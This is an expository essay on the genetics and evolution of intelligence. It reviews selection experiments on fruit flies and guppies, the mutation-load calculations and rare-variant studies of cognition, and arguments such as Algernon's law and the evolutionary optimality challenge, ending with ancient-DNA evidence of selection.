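Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, bred fruit flies in conditions that rewarded learning. In each generation, about 150 flies from each line could lay eggs on an orange-flavoured or a pineapple-flavoured jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Mery then replaced both with fresh jellies without quinine. The next generation came only from eggs laid at least three hours later on the flavour that had not been bitter. The bitter flavour alternated each generation, so flies could not succeed just by preferring one fruit. Eight lines underwent this selection, and eight control lines never encountered quinine.

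At first the flies showed no sign of learning in this test. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided the flavour that had been bitter. Progress then slowed, perhaps because an accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 had shrunk some lines and removed useful genetic variation from them. Mery, Pont and colleagues (2007) report in *Experimental evolution of olfactory memory in Drosophila melanogaster* that the share of eggs laid on the correct jelly rose by only about 10 percentage points between generations 48 and 110.

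The selected flies learned faster and remembered longer, but with enough training the controls learned just as well. One 45-minute lesson changed the selected flies' choices, while the controls needed 135 to 225 minutes. After 315 minutes, both groups made nearly the same choices. Three hours after a long lesson, the selected flies still avoided the bitter flavour, whereas the controls had forgotten it within two hours. These group scores show clearly that the average fly improved, but not whether the selected flies learned faster than the quickest founders.

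The improvement was more general than in Tryon's rats. The selected flies also did better with apple and tomato jellies, which were new to them. When Mery and colleagues then taught flies to associate a smell with violent shaking, the selected flies learned faster and remembered better a day later. However, the selected lines that scored best on one form of lasting memory tended to score worst on another.

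Selection for learning does not always work. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Kawecki mentions a failed attempt to breed flies for avoiding a smell they had learned to associate with shaking, although the lines bred on bitter jelly had improved at much the same task.

### What the flies lost

Mery tested whether selection had drawbacks by putting ten eggs from a selected or control line in a vial with ten eggs from a weak, white-eyed strain. When food was fairly plentiful, about 70 per cent of the larvae from both selected and control lines survived, with no clear difference between them. When food was scarce, control flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, while selected flies made up about 55 per cent in theirs.

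Inbreeding does not seem to explain the selected lines' reduced ability to compete, although each line was small. Crossing the lines with one another should have reversed the effects of inbreeding, because different lines would have accumulated different harmful variants, but the crosses competed no better than their parents. Mery thinks hitchhiking, in which a harmful variant spreads because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, is also unlikely, because the founding stock was large and had been interbreeding for about 14 generations.

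Breeding flies for other traits and then testing their learning gives better evidence of a real trade-off. Flies bred to survive on very poor food became worse at learning, as did flies bred to age slowly. Genetic hitchhiking would have to produce the same loss in separate experiments, so it is more likely that some variants improve learning and harm other traits.

The crosses also learned about 40 per cent less well than the selected lines, although Mery had tested the two in different generations. Like the maize crosses, they fell short of the midpoint expected from additive effects. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* describes the pattern as a sign of strong epistasis. Each line may have built up its own combination of variants, which crossing broke apart. Hsu's best genome could have the same problem.

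Faster learning seems to have had smaller drawbacks in parasitic wasps. *What are the costs of learning?* reports on wasps that formed associations with rewards more readily after ten generations of selection. Their brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps, and the researchers found only modest trade-offs. The drawbacks of better learning may therefore depend on the species, or on which variants selection favours.

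### Guppies with larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and other biologists selected guppies for brain size instead of learning. Because they couldn't weigh a living fish's brain, they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. In each of three groups of 75 pairs, they used the offspring of the quarter with the largest brains for their body size to start a large-brained line, and the offspring of the quarter with the smallest to start a small-brained line.

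*Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that after two generations the lines differed in brain size by 7.7 per cent in males and 9.0 per cent in females. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 per cent, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, and the large-brained fish had 11.9 per cent more neurons.

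These figures compare lines bred in opposite directions, so they overstate how much the large-brained fish differed from the founders. If the heritability of brain size was 0.5, two generations of this selection would have raised the average by about 0.9 SDs, and many of the founders would still have had larger brains than the average large-brained fish.

After two generations of selection, females from the large-brained lines did better on a task that involved telling numbers of objects apart. Males did not, possibly because male guppies are hard to motivate with food. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained males learned the route through a maze faster when the reward was a female at the end.

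Other results are less favourable. A later test of 96 seventh-generation females repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward, and brain size did not predict the strategies the fish used to learn. Healy and Rowe disputed whether the early number test had shown better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that larger brains went with a more "proactive" personality, and a bolder fish could do well in a test without being a better learner. Larger brains therefore seem to help with some tasks, but there is little sign of a general gain. All of these results come from the same set of lines.

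The large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring, according to Scientific American. *Being smart comes at a price* reports that each offspring was the normal size. But *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency and juvenile growth* found that the young females grew more slowly for their first ten weeks. This fits the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that animals make up for the energy a larger brain uses by spending less on other organs that need a lot of energy, such as the gut.

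Inbreeding is a poor explanation for the drawbacks, because the researchers never mated siblings, and they bred the small-brained lines in the same way. Genetic hitchhiking is harder to exclude, though similar harmful variants would have to have been inherited along with large brains in three separate lines. The drawbacks may well come from having more brain tissue, in which case better learning would not necessarily cause them.

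Large brains also brought benefits outside the learning tests. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones when a predator was present. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that males with larger brains had more developed sexual traits. Whether the benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks therefore depends on where the guppy lives.

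### Do the costs shrink when food is plentiful?

Larvae of flies bred for better learning competed poorly only when food was short. Kawecki adds that in good conditions, the selected flies matched the controls in survival to adulthood, speed of development, body size and early fertility. The act of learning also reduced egg laying in selected flies that had to learn repeatedly on poor food.

Other drawbacks appeared without any obvious food shortage. The selected female flies died 15 per cent sooner than the controls and the males 10 per cent sooner, and the females' fertility fell faster with age. The guppies had fewer offspring even though they were fed regularly in their tanks. More food might have helped them, but a fish with a smaller gut may not be able to use it.

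People in rich societies could easily supply the extra energy. According to Kawecki, the brain uses about 20 per cent of an adult's resting energy, so a brain that needed 10 per cent more energy would raise the total by 2 per cent. For someone who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, that is 30 kilocalories, or less than half a slice of bread. The increase would be proportionally larger for infants, whose brains can use up to half of their resting energy, but still small for a well-fed child.

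Even with plentiful food, a baby with a larger head would be harder to deliver, and a variant that improves learning could still speed up ageing. No one knows whether the variants that raise human intelligence have side effects like those in flies. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the expensive-tissue hypothesis, hesitates to extend the guppy result to other species and asks for similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

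The drawbacks found in these experiments also do not always harm the individual. Having 19 per cent fewer offspring is a serious disadvantage under natural selection. But most people in rich countries already choose to have far fewer children than they could, so a similar drop in fertility would matter much less to them than a shorter life.

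## Harmful mutations and the gap between typical people and their genetic best

Breeding improves a trait by spreading variants that help it, but removing variants that damage it would also improve it. Every child has some mutations that neither parent had, and inherits older ones from both. If many of these slightly lower intelligence, an ordinary person may be much less intelligent than the same genome could make them with those mutations repaired.

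### Why harmful mutations persist

*The effect of paternal age on offspring intelligence and personality* (Arslan, Penke and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that each person has about 70 new mutations, of which about 2.2 reduce fitness. Selection removes harmful variants slowly. If carriers have 1 per cent fewer children than other people, the variant loses only about 1 per cent of its copies each generation.

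Eventually new copies arise as fast as selection removes old ones, a state called mutation-selection balance. Let u be the chance that a particular harmful variant arises in one copy of the genome in one generation, s the fraction by which it reduces a carrier's number of children, and q its frequency. Mutation adds u to the frequency each generation and selection removes about s × q. The two are equal when:

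q = u / s

A person's two copies of the genome contain about six billion letters, so 70 new mutations per person give a mutation rate, u, of about 1.2 in 100 million per letter. If the strength of selection against a variant, s, is 1 per cent, its frequency, q, is about 1.2 in a million, and about one person in 430,000 carries it.

Each of these variants is very rare, but they can arise in so many places that everyone carries some. If each person gains U new harmful mutations and selection removes a fraction s of the existing ones, the average person carries U/s. If U is 2.2, the average person carries 22 variants when s is 10 per cent, 220 when it is 1 per cent, and 2,200 when it is 0.1 per cent.

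Arslan and colleagues note that 2.2 harmful mutations per person would be implausibly many if selection could remove only one each time a carrier failed to reproduce. But if the people with the most harmful mutations have the fewest children, selection removes several at once.

### Calculating the loss

Suppose that the average person carries m variants that lower a trait, and that each lowers it by an amount a, measured in SDs. If the variants are rare and independent, the number per person follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The variance they cause in the trait is then m × a². Call this f, the fraction of the trait's total variance that comes from harmful variants. Each variant must cost √(f/m) SDs, so the average person's total loss is:

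m × a = √(m × f)

If m is 100 and f is 0.1, the loss is about 3.2 SDs, or 47 IQ points, and each variant lowers IQ by about half a point. This applies Hsu's calculation for common variants to very rare ones. The result depends heavily on both m and f, as the table shows.

| Harmful variants per person (m) | Loss if they cause 1% of variance | 10% of variance | 50% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 SDs | 1.0 | 2.2 |
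| 100 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10 | 22 |

Harmful mutations can greatly lower everyone's intelligence while causing only small differences between people. If people carry about 1,000 harmful variants on average, the standard deviation is only about 32, so nearly everyone loses about the same amount. Studies that compare people can't detect the shared part of the loss.

The Poisson assumption is roughly right. In *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, Marioni, Penke and colleagues (2014) counted about 185 rare protein-altering variants per person in two groups of Scots, with an SD of 16.7. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would have an SD of 13.6.

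The assumption that all mutations have equal effects is worse, because their effects range from trivial to disabling. Unequal effects shrink the total loss, as in Hsu's calculation. If the SD of the effects is twice their average, the loss falls from 3.2 SDs to 1.4.

### Rare damage to genes

Damage is easiest to recognise in the exome, the roughly 1 per cent of the genome that codes for proteins. *Exome sequencing and analysis of 454,787 UK Biobank participants* reports that a typical person has 214 variants that probably stop a gene from working, and 9,292 missense variants, which change one building block of a protein. Most of these must do little harm, since healthy people carry so many. Researchers therefore focus on very rare variants in "constrained" genes, where damaging variants are unusually scarce, presumably because selection removes them.

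Ganna, Genovese and colleagues (2016), in *Ultra-rare disruptive and damaging mutations influence educational attainment*, studied 14,133 people from Sweden, Estonia and Finland. They counted only variants that appeared once in a study and never in 60,706 other exomes. Each variant that disrupted a constrained gene was associated with 3.1 months less education, or 6.5 months if the gene was especially active in the brain. Equally rare variants that left the protein unchanged had no detectable effect, so differences in ancestry are unlikely to explain the result. About a third of the people had schizophrenia, but the effect also appeared in those without it.

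Education is only an indirect measure of ability. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) analyzed tests of reasoning and reaction time as well as education in about 320,000 UK Biobank members. People with more truncating variants, which cut a protein short, did worse on all three measures.

Chen and colleagues also traced effects to eight individual genes. Carriers of a truncating variant in one of them, KDM5B, scored 0.55 SDs lower on reasoning, or about 8 IQ points, although only 79 carriers had taken the test. Experiments on mice support a causal effect, since mice with one broken copy of the gene did worse on memory tests than normal mice, and mice with two did even worse.

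In the newest study, *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) used four tests to measure general ability in 75,188 UK Biobank members without schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability. Each very rare truncating variant in a constrained gene lowered ability by 0.071 SDs, and each damaging missense variant lowered it by 0.040 SDs. Slightly more common variants of the same kinds had no clear effect, as we would expect if selection keeps the most harmful variants rare.

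In this sample, 15.8 per cent of people carried at least one of the truncating variants and 20.5 per cent at least one of the missense variants. If the number of variants per person follows a Poisson distribution, people carried an average of 0.17 truncating and 0.23 missense variants. Multiplying these averages by the variants' effects gives a total loss of only 0.02 SDs per person, or a third of an IQ point.

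The true loss is probably larger. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and better off than the general population, and people with damaging variants are less likely to complete the tests. The tests are also short and noisy, which makes effects look smaller in standard deviations. More importantly, the count leaves out both the 99 per cent of the genome outside the exome and milder damage that current methods can't distinguish from harmless variation.

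Marioni and colleagues used a broader count, comparing the total number of rare protein-altering variants with intelligence in about 1,500 Scots who had taken a test at age 11 and again in old age. They found no significant relationship at either age. But they could not have reliably detected a loss of 0.002 SDs per variant, which over 185 variants would add up to 0.37 SDs, or 5 or 6 IQ points.

### Deletions and duplications

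Copy-number variants are mutations that delete or duplicate a long stretch of DNA. *Genetic copy number variants, cognition and psychosis* pooled results from about 18,700 people and found that the length of deletions had a correlation of −0.04 with IQ, which means it explained less than 0.2 per cent of the variance. For duplications the correlation was about zero. The first claim about the effect of these variants on intelligence was far too strong. *Rare Copy Number Deletions Predict Individual Variation in Intelligence* reported, from a sample of 74 people with alcohol dependence, that the total length of rare deletions explained 9 per cent of the variance in IQ, and 45 per cent among the white participants. Bagshaw, Horwood and colleagues (2013), in *No Effect of Genome-Wide Copy Number Variation on Measures of Intelligence*, found no such effect in 723 New Zealanders.

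Total length is a crude measure, because a long deletion may contain nothing important. Effects are clearer when researchers count the constrained genes involved, as *Copy-number variants and polygenic risk for intelligence* did in 169,804 people without autism. Ability was 0.11 SDs lower per unit of burden for deletions and 0.06 SDs lower for duplications.

Both extra and missing copies of a gene can therefore lower ability. For many of these genes, the usual number of copies seems to be near the best, at least while the rest of the genome stays the same.

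In *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?*, Thomas and Robertson (2016) describe a study of 152,728 UK Biobank members in which people who carried specific disease-causing copy-number variants but had no diagnosed disorder did worse on every test. They also report from Ganna's study that carrying such a variant was associated with 7.6 months less education. But only 1.34 per cent of people carried one, so the average loss across everyone was about three days.

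### Related parents

Many harmful variants do little damage when a person's other copy of the gene works. If the parents are related, their child can inherit the same faulty copy from both. Children of related parents have longer runs of homozygosity, which are stretches of DNA where the two copies are identical. If such variants lower intelligence, people with more of these runs should score lower on intelligence tests.

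Ganna and colleagues found that people with more of their genome in such runs had less education, though the runs explained only 0.2 per cent of the variance. Some of this association could come from differences between families, since distantly related parents may also live in smaller or poorer communities. The gene KDM5B gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. People with one broken copy usually score within the normal range, while two broken copies cause intellectual disability.

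An ordinary person would gain little from having harmful recessive mutations repaired. Someone with unrelated parents may carry many variants that would be harmful in two copies, but fixing them would mainly help that person's descendants.

### How much of the variance is rare

In every study that compared them, common variants explained more of the variance than rare ones. In Ganna's study, a polygenic score built from common variants explained 2.9 per cent of the variance in education, against 0.4 per cent for ultra-rare damaging variants and 0.1 per cent for copy-number variants. Chen and colleagues found 1.3 per cent for common variants and 0.2 per cent for rare ones. Both kinds of score are incomplete, so neither comparison gives the true share of variance explained by each kind of variant.

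Heritability estimates are consistent with rare variants mattering more. Marioni and colleagues cite estimates of 50 to 80 per cent from studies of twins and families, but only 30 to 50 per cent from common variants, and suggest that recent mutations could explain some of the gap. More recent estimates are lower but still show a gap. Karadag and colleagues estimated 19 per cent from common variants, and Wainschtein and colleagues estimated 33 per cent from whole genomes.

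Those two studies used different tests, so subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough idea of what rare variants contribute. If they contributed 14 per cent, all of it from harmful variants, and each person carried 100 of those, the average loss would be 3.7 SDs. That is more than 170 times the loss calculated from the variants Fenner and colleagues measured. The variants researchers can already identify give a minimum for the loss, and almost all of any estimate above that depends on guesses about m.

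New mutations seem to be more harmful than inherited ones. *Family-based analysis of the contribution of rare and common genetic variants* compared people with schizophrenia who had done well or badly at school. Of the 13 new damaging mutations in genes linked to developmental disorders, 12 were in people who had done badly. Inherited damaging variants in the same genes were about equally common in both groups. Inherited variants come from parents who were healthy enough to have children, so selection has already had a chance to remove the most harmful ones.

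### Older fathers

A father passes on about two more new mutations for each extra year of his age. If new mutations noticeably lower intelligence, children of older fathers should score lower than their parents' scores would predict.

Arslan and colleagues tested this with 1,898 pairs of twins from Minnesota. Before any adjustment, an extra decade of father's age went with a score 0.12 SDs higher, the opposite of the predicted effect. But more intelligent parents had children later, and adjusting for both parents' IQs changed the figure to −0.04. Adjusting for birth order, birth weight and birth complications as well brought it to −0.01, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.04.

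Larger studies are also unconvincing. Arslan and colleagues describe a study of 33,437 children in which those with older fathers had lower scores, but most of the associations faded once other researchers allowed for factors such as the mother's education. A study of 155,875 young people in Stockholm found that children of older fathers did not tend to do worse at school.

These results rule out a large effect of father's age, but they barely constrain estimates of the total load. A father who is ten years older passes on about 20 more new mutations, of which about 0.6 would be harmful if the usual proportion holds. In the example with 100 harmful variants and a total loss of 3.2 SDs, each variant lowers the score by about 0.03 SDs, so ten extra years of father's age would lower a child's score by only 0.02 SDs. The Minnesota study was far too small to detect that. It also excluded twins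 with major disabilities, who are the most likely to have a seriously harmful new mutation.

Comparing siblings would remove many differences between families, but researchers would still have to separate the father's age from birth order, because he is always older when a later child is born. In the Minnesota study, each additional older sibling was associated with a score 0.11 to 0.16 SDs lower, several times the effect the researchers were looking for.

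### Do very intelligent people carry fewer?

If harmful variants lower intelligence, the most able people should have fewer of them. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 people from about the top 0.03 per cent of the ability range with 3,253 people from the general population. The able group qualified through their scores on university entrance exams taken at age 12.

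No single variant or gene reliably distinguished the groups. Spain and colleagues then examined 467 rare variants that were at least weakly associated with group membership. Those more frequent in the able group outnumbered the others by 3.4 to 1, but chance alone would have produced a ratio of 6.4 to 1 because the groups differed in size. So fewer rare variants than expected were associated with high intelligence, as would happen if rare variants usually do harm. Spain and colleagues could not rule out differences in ancestry as the cause.

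Even if the load is heavy, very able people would still carry most of the usual number of harmful variants. In the example with m = 100 and f = 0.1, the number of harmful variants a person carries correlates with ability at −0.32. People in the top 0.03 per cent average about 3.7 SDs above the mean in ability, so they would carry about 88 harmful variants instead of 100. Most of their advantage would come from other things, such as common variants and a good environment.

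The test was also poorly suited to finding those 12 missing variants. Spain and colleagues used a chip that detects only variants already known from other people's DNA, so it misses variants found in only one family, which include many of the most harmful ones.

### Load, balancing selection or chance

Harmful mutations may explain why people still differ genetically in intelligence, even if intelligence helps them survive and reproduce. According to Arslan and colleagues, Keller and Miller argued that severe mental illnesses persist because rare, recent mutations keep causing them. Penke and others argued similarly that so many genes affect intelligence through the brain that mutations would keep damaging some of them, and selection would never remove all the damage. In support, Marioni and colleagues point out that people with higher general ability tend to live longer, be healthier and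 have better sperm quality, as we might expect if the same mutations damaged many parts of the body.

The rival theory, balancing selection, holds that a variant can help in some circumstances and harm in others, so selection keeps both versions. The fruit flies that learned better but competed poorly when food was scarce show how this could happen. Penke and colleagues thought balancing selection explained differences in personality better than differences in intelligence. Thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. Unless they have larger effects on something else, selection on each would be very weak, so it is also hard to see how balancing selection could preserve them.

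The third possibility is that many variants do so little harm that chance determines how common they become. Humanity's effective population size is commonly estimated at about 10,000 for most of its history. At that size, chance outweighs selection when s is below about 1 in 20,000. Mutation-selection balance could keep a one-letter variant at a frequency of 10 per cent only if s were about 1 in 8.5 million, some 400 times below that threshold. So it can't explain the frequencies of most common variants, which account for more of the measured differences in intelligence than rare ones do.

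Studies of extreme ability also suggest that seriously harmful mutations are not the main source of ordinary differences in intelligence. Spain and colleagues cite research on 3 million Swedish conscripts, including 360,000 pairs of siblings. Very high intelligence ran in families as much as ordinary differences did, but severe intellectual disability did not. Severe disability often results from new mutations, which siblings rarely share.

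This evidence suggests that rare harmful mutations lower intelligence but cause only a minority of the genetic variation in the normal range. For Grace to be right that people differ because of broken parts, most of the breakage would then have to come from common variants that are each very slightly harmful. Hsu's data give this some support, since the rarer version of a variant was usually associated with lower ability.

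### What repair would achieve

An editor could in principle correct a genome without knowing what each variant does, by replacing every rare variant with the version most people carry. This would remove some helpful variants, but mutations are much more likely to damage a working system than to improve it.

Replacing harmful mutations with the common versions is a safer extrapolation than Hsu's best genome, because nearly everyone already has each replacement. The effects of a few harmful variants also seem to add up. Kingdom, Beaumont and colleagues found this among people with two to five damaging variants in genes linked to developmental disorders, in *Genetic modifiers of rare variants in monogenic developmental disorder loci* (2024). It is less clear how rare variants combine with common ones. Ganna and colleagues found that a good polygenic score helped less in people with damaging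 variants, but Chen and colleagues found no such interaction in a much larger sample.

Nobody has tested the effect of removing all of a person's harmful mutations. If the average person carries 100 harmful variants, the chance of being born with none is about one in 10⁴³. A mutation-free person would therefore be unprecedented, like someone with all of Hsu's favourable variants, even though every part of their genome would be ordinary.

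The gains available now are small for most people. Repairing a typical truncating variant in a constrained gene would add about 1 IQ point, and most people carry none of the variants that Fenner and colleagues counted. Someone with a broken copy of KDM5B might gain 8 points, if the repair took place early enough in development.

With the heavier load in the example, complete repair would raise an average person to an IQ of about 147, a level that about one person in 1,300 already reaches. Repair would take people beyond the human range only if they started near the top of it. Someone 6 SDs above average would still carry about 81 of the usual 100 harmful variants, and removing them would add another 2.6 SDs.

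All of these people would still have the human brain design, with the same slow nerve signals and the same limit on head size. If the human mutation rate halved and stayed there long enough, the average loss would also halve, but the limits of other possible designs would not change.

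## Why evolution did not make humans smarter

One objection to the idea that the human brain has much room for improvement comes from natural selection. Intelligence helps people find food, avoid danger and deal with one another. If a simple genetic change could make people much more intelligent without doing any harm, selection should already have spread it to everyone. Perhaps, then, no simple change has that effect, or every one that does also causes some harm.

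### Algernon's law

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) gives the best-known version of the objection: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. Yudkowsky argued that the human brain had expanded enormously in recent evolutionary history, and that the major helpful mutations seemed to have already occurred. He concluded that any simple mutation that could still make people far more intelligent must have side effects that outweigh the benefit.

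The law applies only to simple changes, so it does not cover packages of changes that are harmful one at a time but helpful together. It also concerns only evolutionary disadvantage, and a change that reduces a person's number of children may still be good for the person. Yudkowsky said from the start that the law had exceptions, and by 2002 he was saying only that a simple enhancement is "probably" a disadvantage.

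Finney (2002) doubted that evolution has had enough time. Humans have been diverging in intelligence from other apes for perhaps a million years, or 50,000 generations. Bacteria that reproduce every hour go through that many generations in about six years.

A rough calculation supports Finney. Suppose 10,000 people breed in each generation, carrying 20,000 copies of the genome, and each letter has a 1.2 in 100 million chance of mutating. A letter can change in three ways, so one particular change would arise about four times in 50,000 generations. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, die out by chance. A mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more children has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading each time it arises. With four occurrences, its chance of ever spreading is only about 8 per cent.

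But if any of 100 mutations would have the same effect, the chance that at least one of them spread is over 99.9 per cent. Algernon's law is therefore fairly convincing for improvements that many mutations could produce, such as a slightly larger brain, but weak for an improvement that depends on one specific mutation.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the objection into a test for proposed enhancements, the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved to have it? They accept three kinds of answer.

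**Conditions have changed.** Hunter-gatherers needed to notice predators and enemies while doing other things, whereas office workers need to concentrate on a text or spreadsheet for hours. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the paper, suggests that people might now benefit from being less distractible. It also points out that there has been little selection specifically for reading or formal mathematics. Fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve both, though they might also weaken smell or navigation.

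Selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but people may value a good memory or a talent for mathematics for other reasons. Yudkowsky, for example, wanted to be able to work on one task for life without burning out, but boredom and fatigue may have stopped our ancestors from putting all their energy into projects that didn't help them reproduce.

**Evolution could not produce the better design.** No animal could have evolved high-performance silicon chips, however useful they might have been to its brain. Evolution can also fail to separate a gene's good effects from its bad ones. The gene variant APOE ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. Bostrom and colleagues suggest giving people the variant for early life and silencing it later.

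An explanation of why evolution did not make humans smarter has to fit the particular enhancement. Stimulants such as modafinil, for example, allow people to sleep less. Sleep saves energy, which matters less to people with plenty of food, but it also has other functions that scientists don't fully understand, so Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about reducing it. Similarly, animals can't grow silicon memory chips, but that does not explain why people didn't evolve better memories made of neurons.

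The challenge is much easier to answer for machines. Silicon circuits were never available to natural selection, and a machine doesn't have to find food, fight off infections or raise children.

### Can there be too much of an ability?

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that increasing a mental ability often makes people worse off. A summary of their paper, the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, compares this to height, where being eight feet tall might be nice but most hearts couldn't pump blood that high.

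Some of these trade-offs occur within a single task. Someone trying to solve a problem has to decide how long to stay with one approach before switching to another. Let F(t) be the progress they make in t seconds on one approach, and let T be the time it takes to switch. Their average rate of progress is:

F(t) / (t + T)

In Hills and Hertwig's example, switching between approaches takes 5 seconds, and progress after t seconds on an approach is F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), so each extra second achieves less than the one before. The best time to switch is after about 2.9 seconds. Switching after 1 second lowers the overall rate of progress by 28 per cent, and switching after 10 seconds lowers it by 36 per cent. A drug that made people persist longer would therefore help those who give up too soon and hinder everyone else. Hills and Hertwig cite one study in which modafinil helped only people with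 lower IQs, and another in which amphetamines helped people who were bad at a word-association task but made the best performers worse.

Other trade-offs are between abilities. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, complained that he was bad at remembering faces because every change of expression made a face look different to him. People with a large working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) often fail to hear their own name in a conversation they are ignoring, which is a weakness only if they needed to hear it.

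The attention example is more about how people use their abilities than how good those abilities are. Someone who could switch approaches in 2.5 seconds instead of 5 could progress about 50 per cent faster, and would do better than before no matter how long they spent on each approach. The drugs may have changed people's persistence without improving anything else.

The general factor also seems to be evidence against trade-offs between abilities, but it doesn't rule them out. If a better memory usually meant worse reasoning, scores on memory and reasoning tests would correlate negatively, and they correlate positively. But rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, even though nobody can spend the same money on both. Able people may likewise have some advantage that helps with everything, such as fewer harmful mutations, and still face trade-offs in how their brains develop.

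Hills and Hertwig accept that the human mind could be better, but they think evolutionary theory makes a mind enhanced in every respect extremely unlikely. Yet someone with an IQ of 145 does better than average on most mental tests, so broad superiority is possible within the human range, even if it may be harder to achieve beyond it.

### Four explanations

There are at least four possible reasons why people aren't more intelligent, and they imply different things about what would happen if someone changed the brain.

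| Explanation | Small genetic changes | A very different design |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Can't raise intelligence | Can't raise it either, if the design is of the kind the ceiling covers |
| Local optimum | Can't raise intelligence | Might raise it a lot |
| Balance of costs and benefits | Can raise intelligence, but reduce reproduction | Might avoid the costs |
| Unfinished selection | Can raise intelligence with no overall cost to reproduction | Might raise it further |

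The human appendix may be a local optimum. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that our ancestors would have been better off without one, because an infected appendix could kill them. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection could not get rid of it gradually.

Neither a hard ceiling nor a local optimum can explain why the average person isn't more intelligent, because small genetic differences already make some people more able than average. The most able people could still be close to a limit, in which case we might expect them to be bunched just below it. IQ scores can't show whether they are, because test publishers fit the scores to a bell curve, but the output of programmers and scientists has a long upper tail and no bunching. This is only weak evidence against a nearby limit, since output also depends on motivation, training and luck.

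If the benefits of higher intelligence are balanced by its drawbacks, variants that raise intelligence should tend to harm other traits. This seems to have happened in the flies bred for learning and the guppies bred for large brains. The human evidence is mixed, since variants that help cognition sometimes raise the risk of epilepsy but more often lower it.

Selection for higher intelligence is plausibly unfinished, because helpful variants spread slowly. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation that a mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage would take 9,200 generations to rise from a frequency of 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent. That is about 260,000 years, longer than modern humans have existed by most estimates. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning it helps only people with two copies, but the figure is right only if each copy helps. A recessive mutation would take about 10 million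 generations, because at first hardly anyone would have two copies.

More than one explanation may be correct, since different variants can persist for different reasons.

### Biological ceilings

Energy is the most commonly mentioned limit. Feeding a large brain was a serious burden for people who often went hungry, but it is much less of a burden in a rich society. Any physical mind needs energy, but a machine can have far more than a human brain, which uses about 15 watts. One megawatt would power about 70,000 human brains.

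Birth limits the size of a baby's head, because walking upright restricts the width of the birth canal. Caesarean sections have relaxed this limit. The brain could also grow for longer after birth, although Bostrom and colleagues note that a longer childhood would have been much riskier for hunter-gatherers. Whales have larger brains than people, so neurons can form brains larger than ours, and the birth canal does not limit machines.

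Wiring is a problem for any large brain. If each neuron stayed connected to the same proportion of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the connections. A large brain therefore has to devote more of its space to wiring, or connect each neuron to a smaller share of the rest. The same relationship applies to machines, but they can be larger than a skull.

Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. Doubling its width doubles the delay unless the nerve fibres conduct faster, which usually requires them to be thicker. This limit applies to every physical mind, because nothing travels faster than light, but nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of that speed. At the speed of light, a signal could cross a machine 150 kilometres wide in less time than a nerve signal takes to cross a human brain 15 centimetres long.

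These limits may explain why human brains aren't much larger or faster. None of them suggests that a machine would have to stop near human intelligence.

### What ancient DNA shows

Researchers can look for unfinished selection by checking whether variants that are now associated with higher test scores used to be rarer. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people.

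Migration can make a genetic variant more common without selection. Akbari and colleagues therefore used the genetic similarity between individuals to predict how common each variant should be, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. The genetic score for height had changed over time by far more than chance could explain, but the evidence of selection disappeared once they corrected for genetic similarity.

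For cognitive traits, the evidence remained. The table shows how far average genetic scores moved per 10,000 years, in SDs of the score.

| Trait that the score predicts today | Change per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 SDs |
| Intelligence test scores | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |

The selection behind these changes was probably very weak. Ten thousand years is about 350 generations, so the intelligence score rose by about 0.002 SDs per generation. That would happen if people whose scores were one SD higher had 0.2 per cent more surviving children. Most of the rise came more than about 2,000 years ago, and the trend has been close to zero since then.

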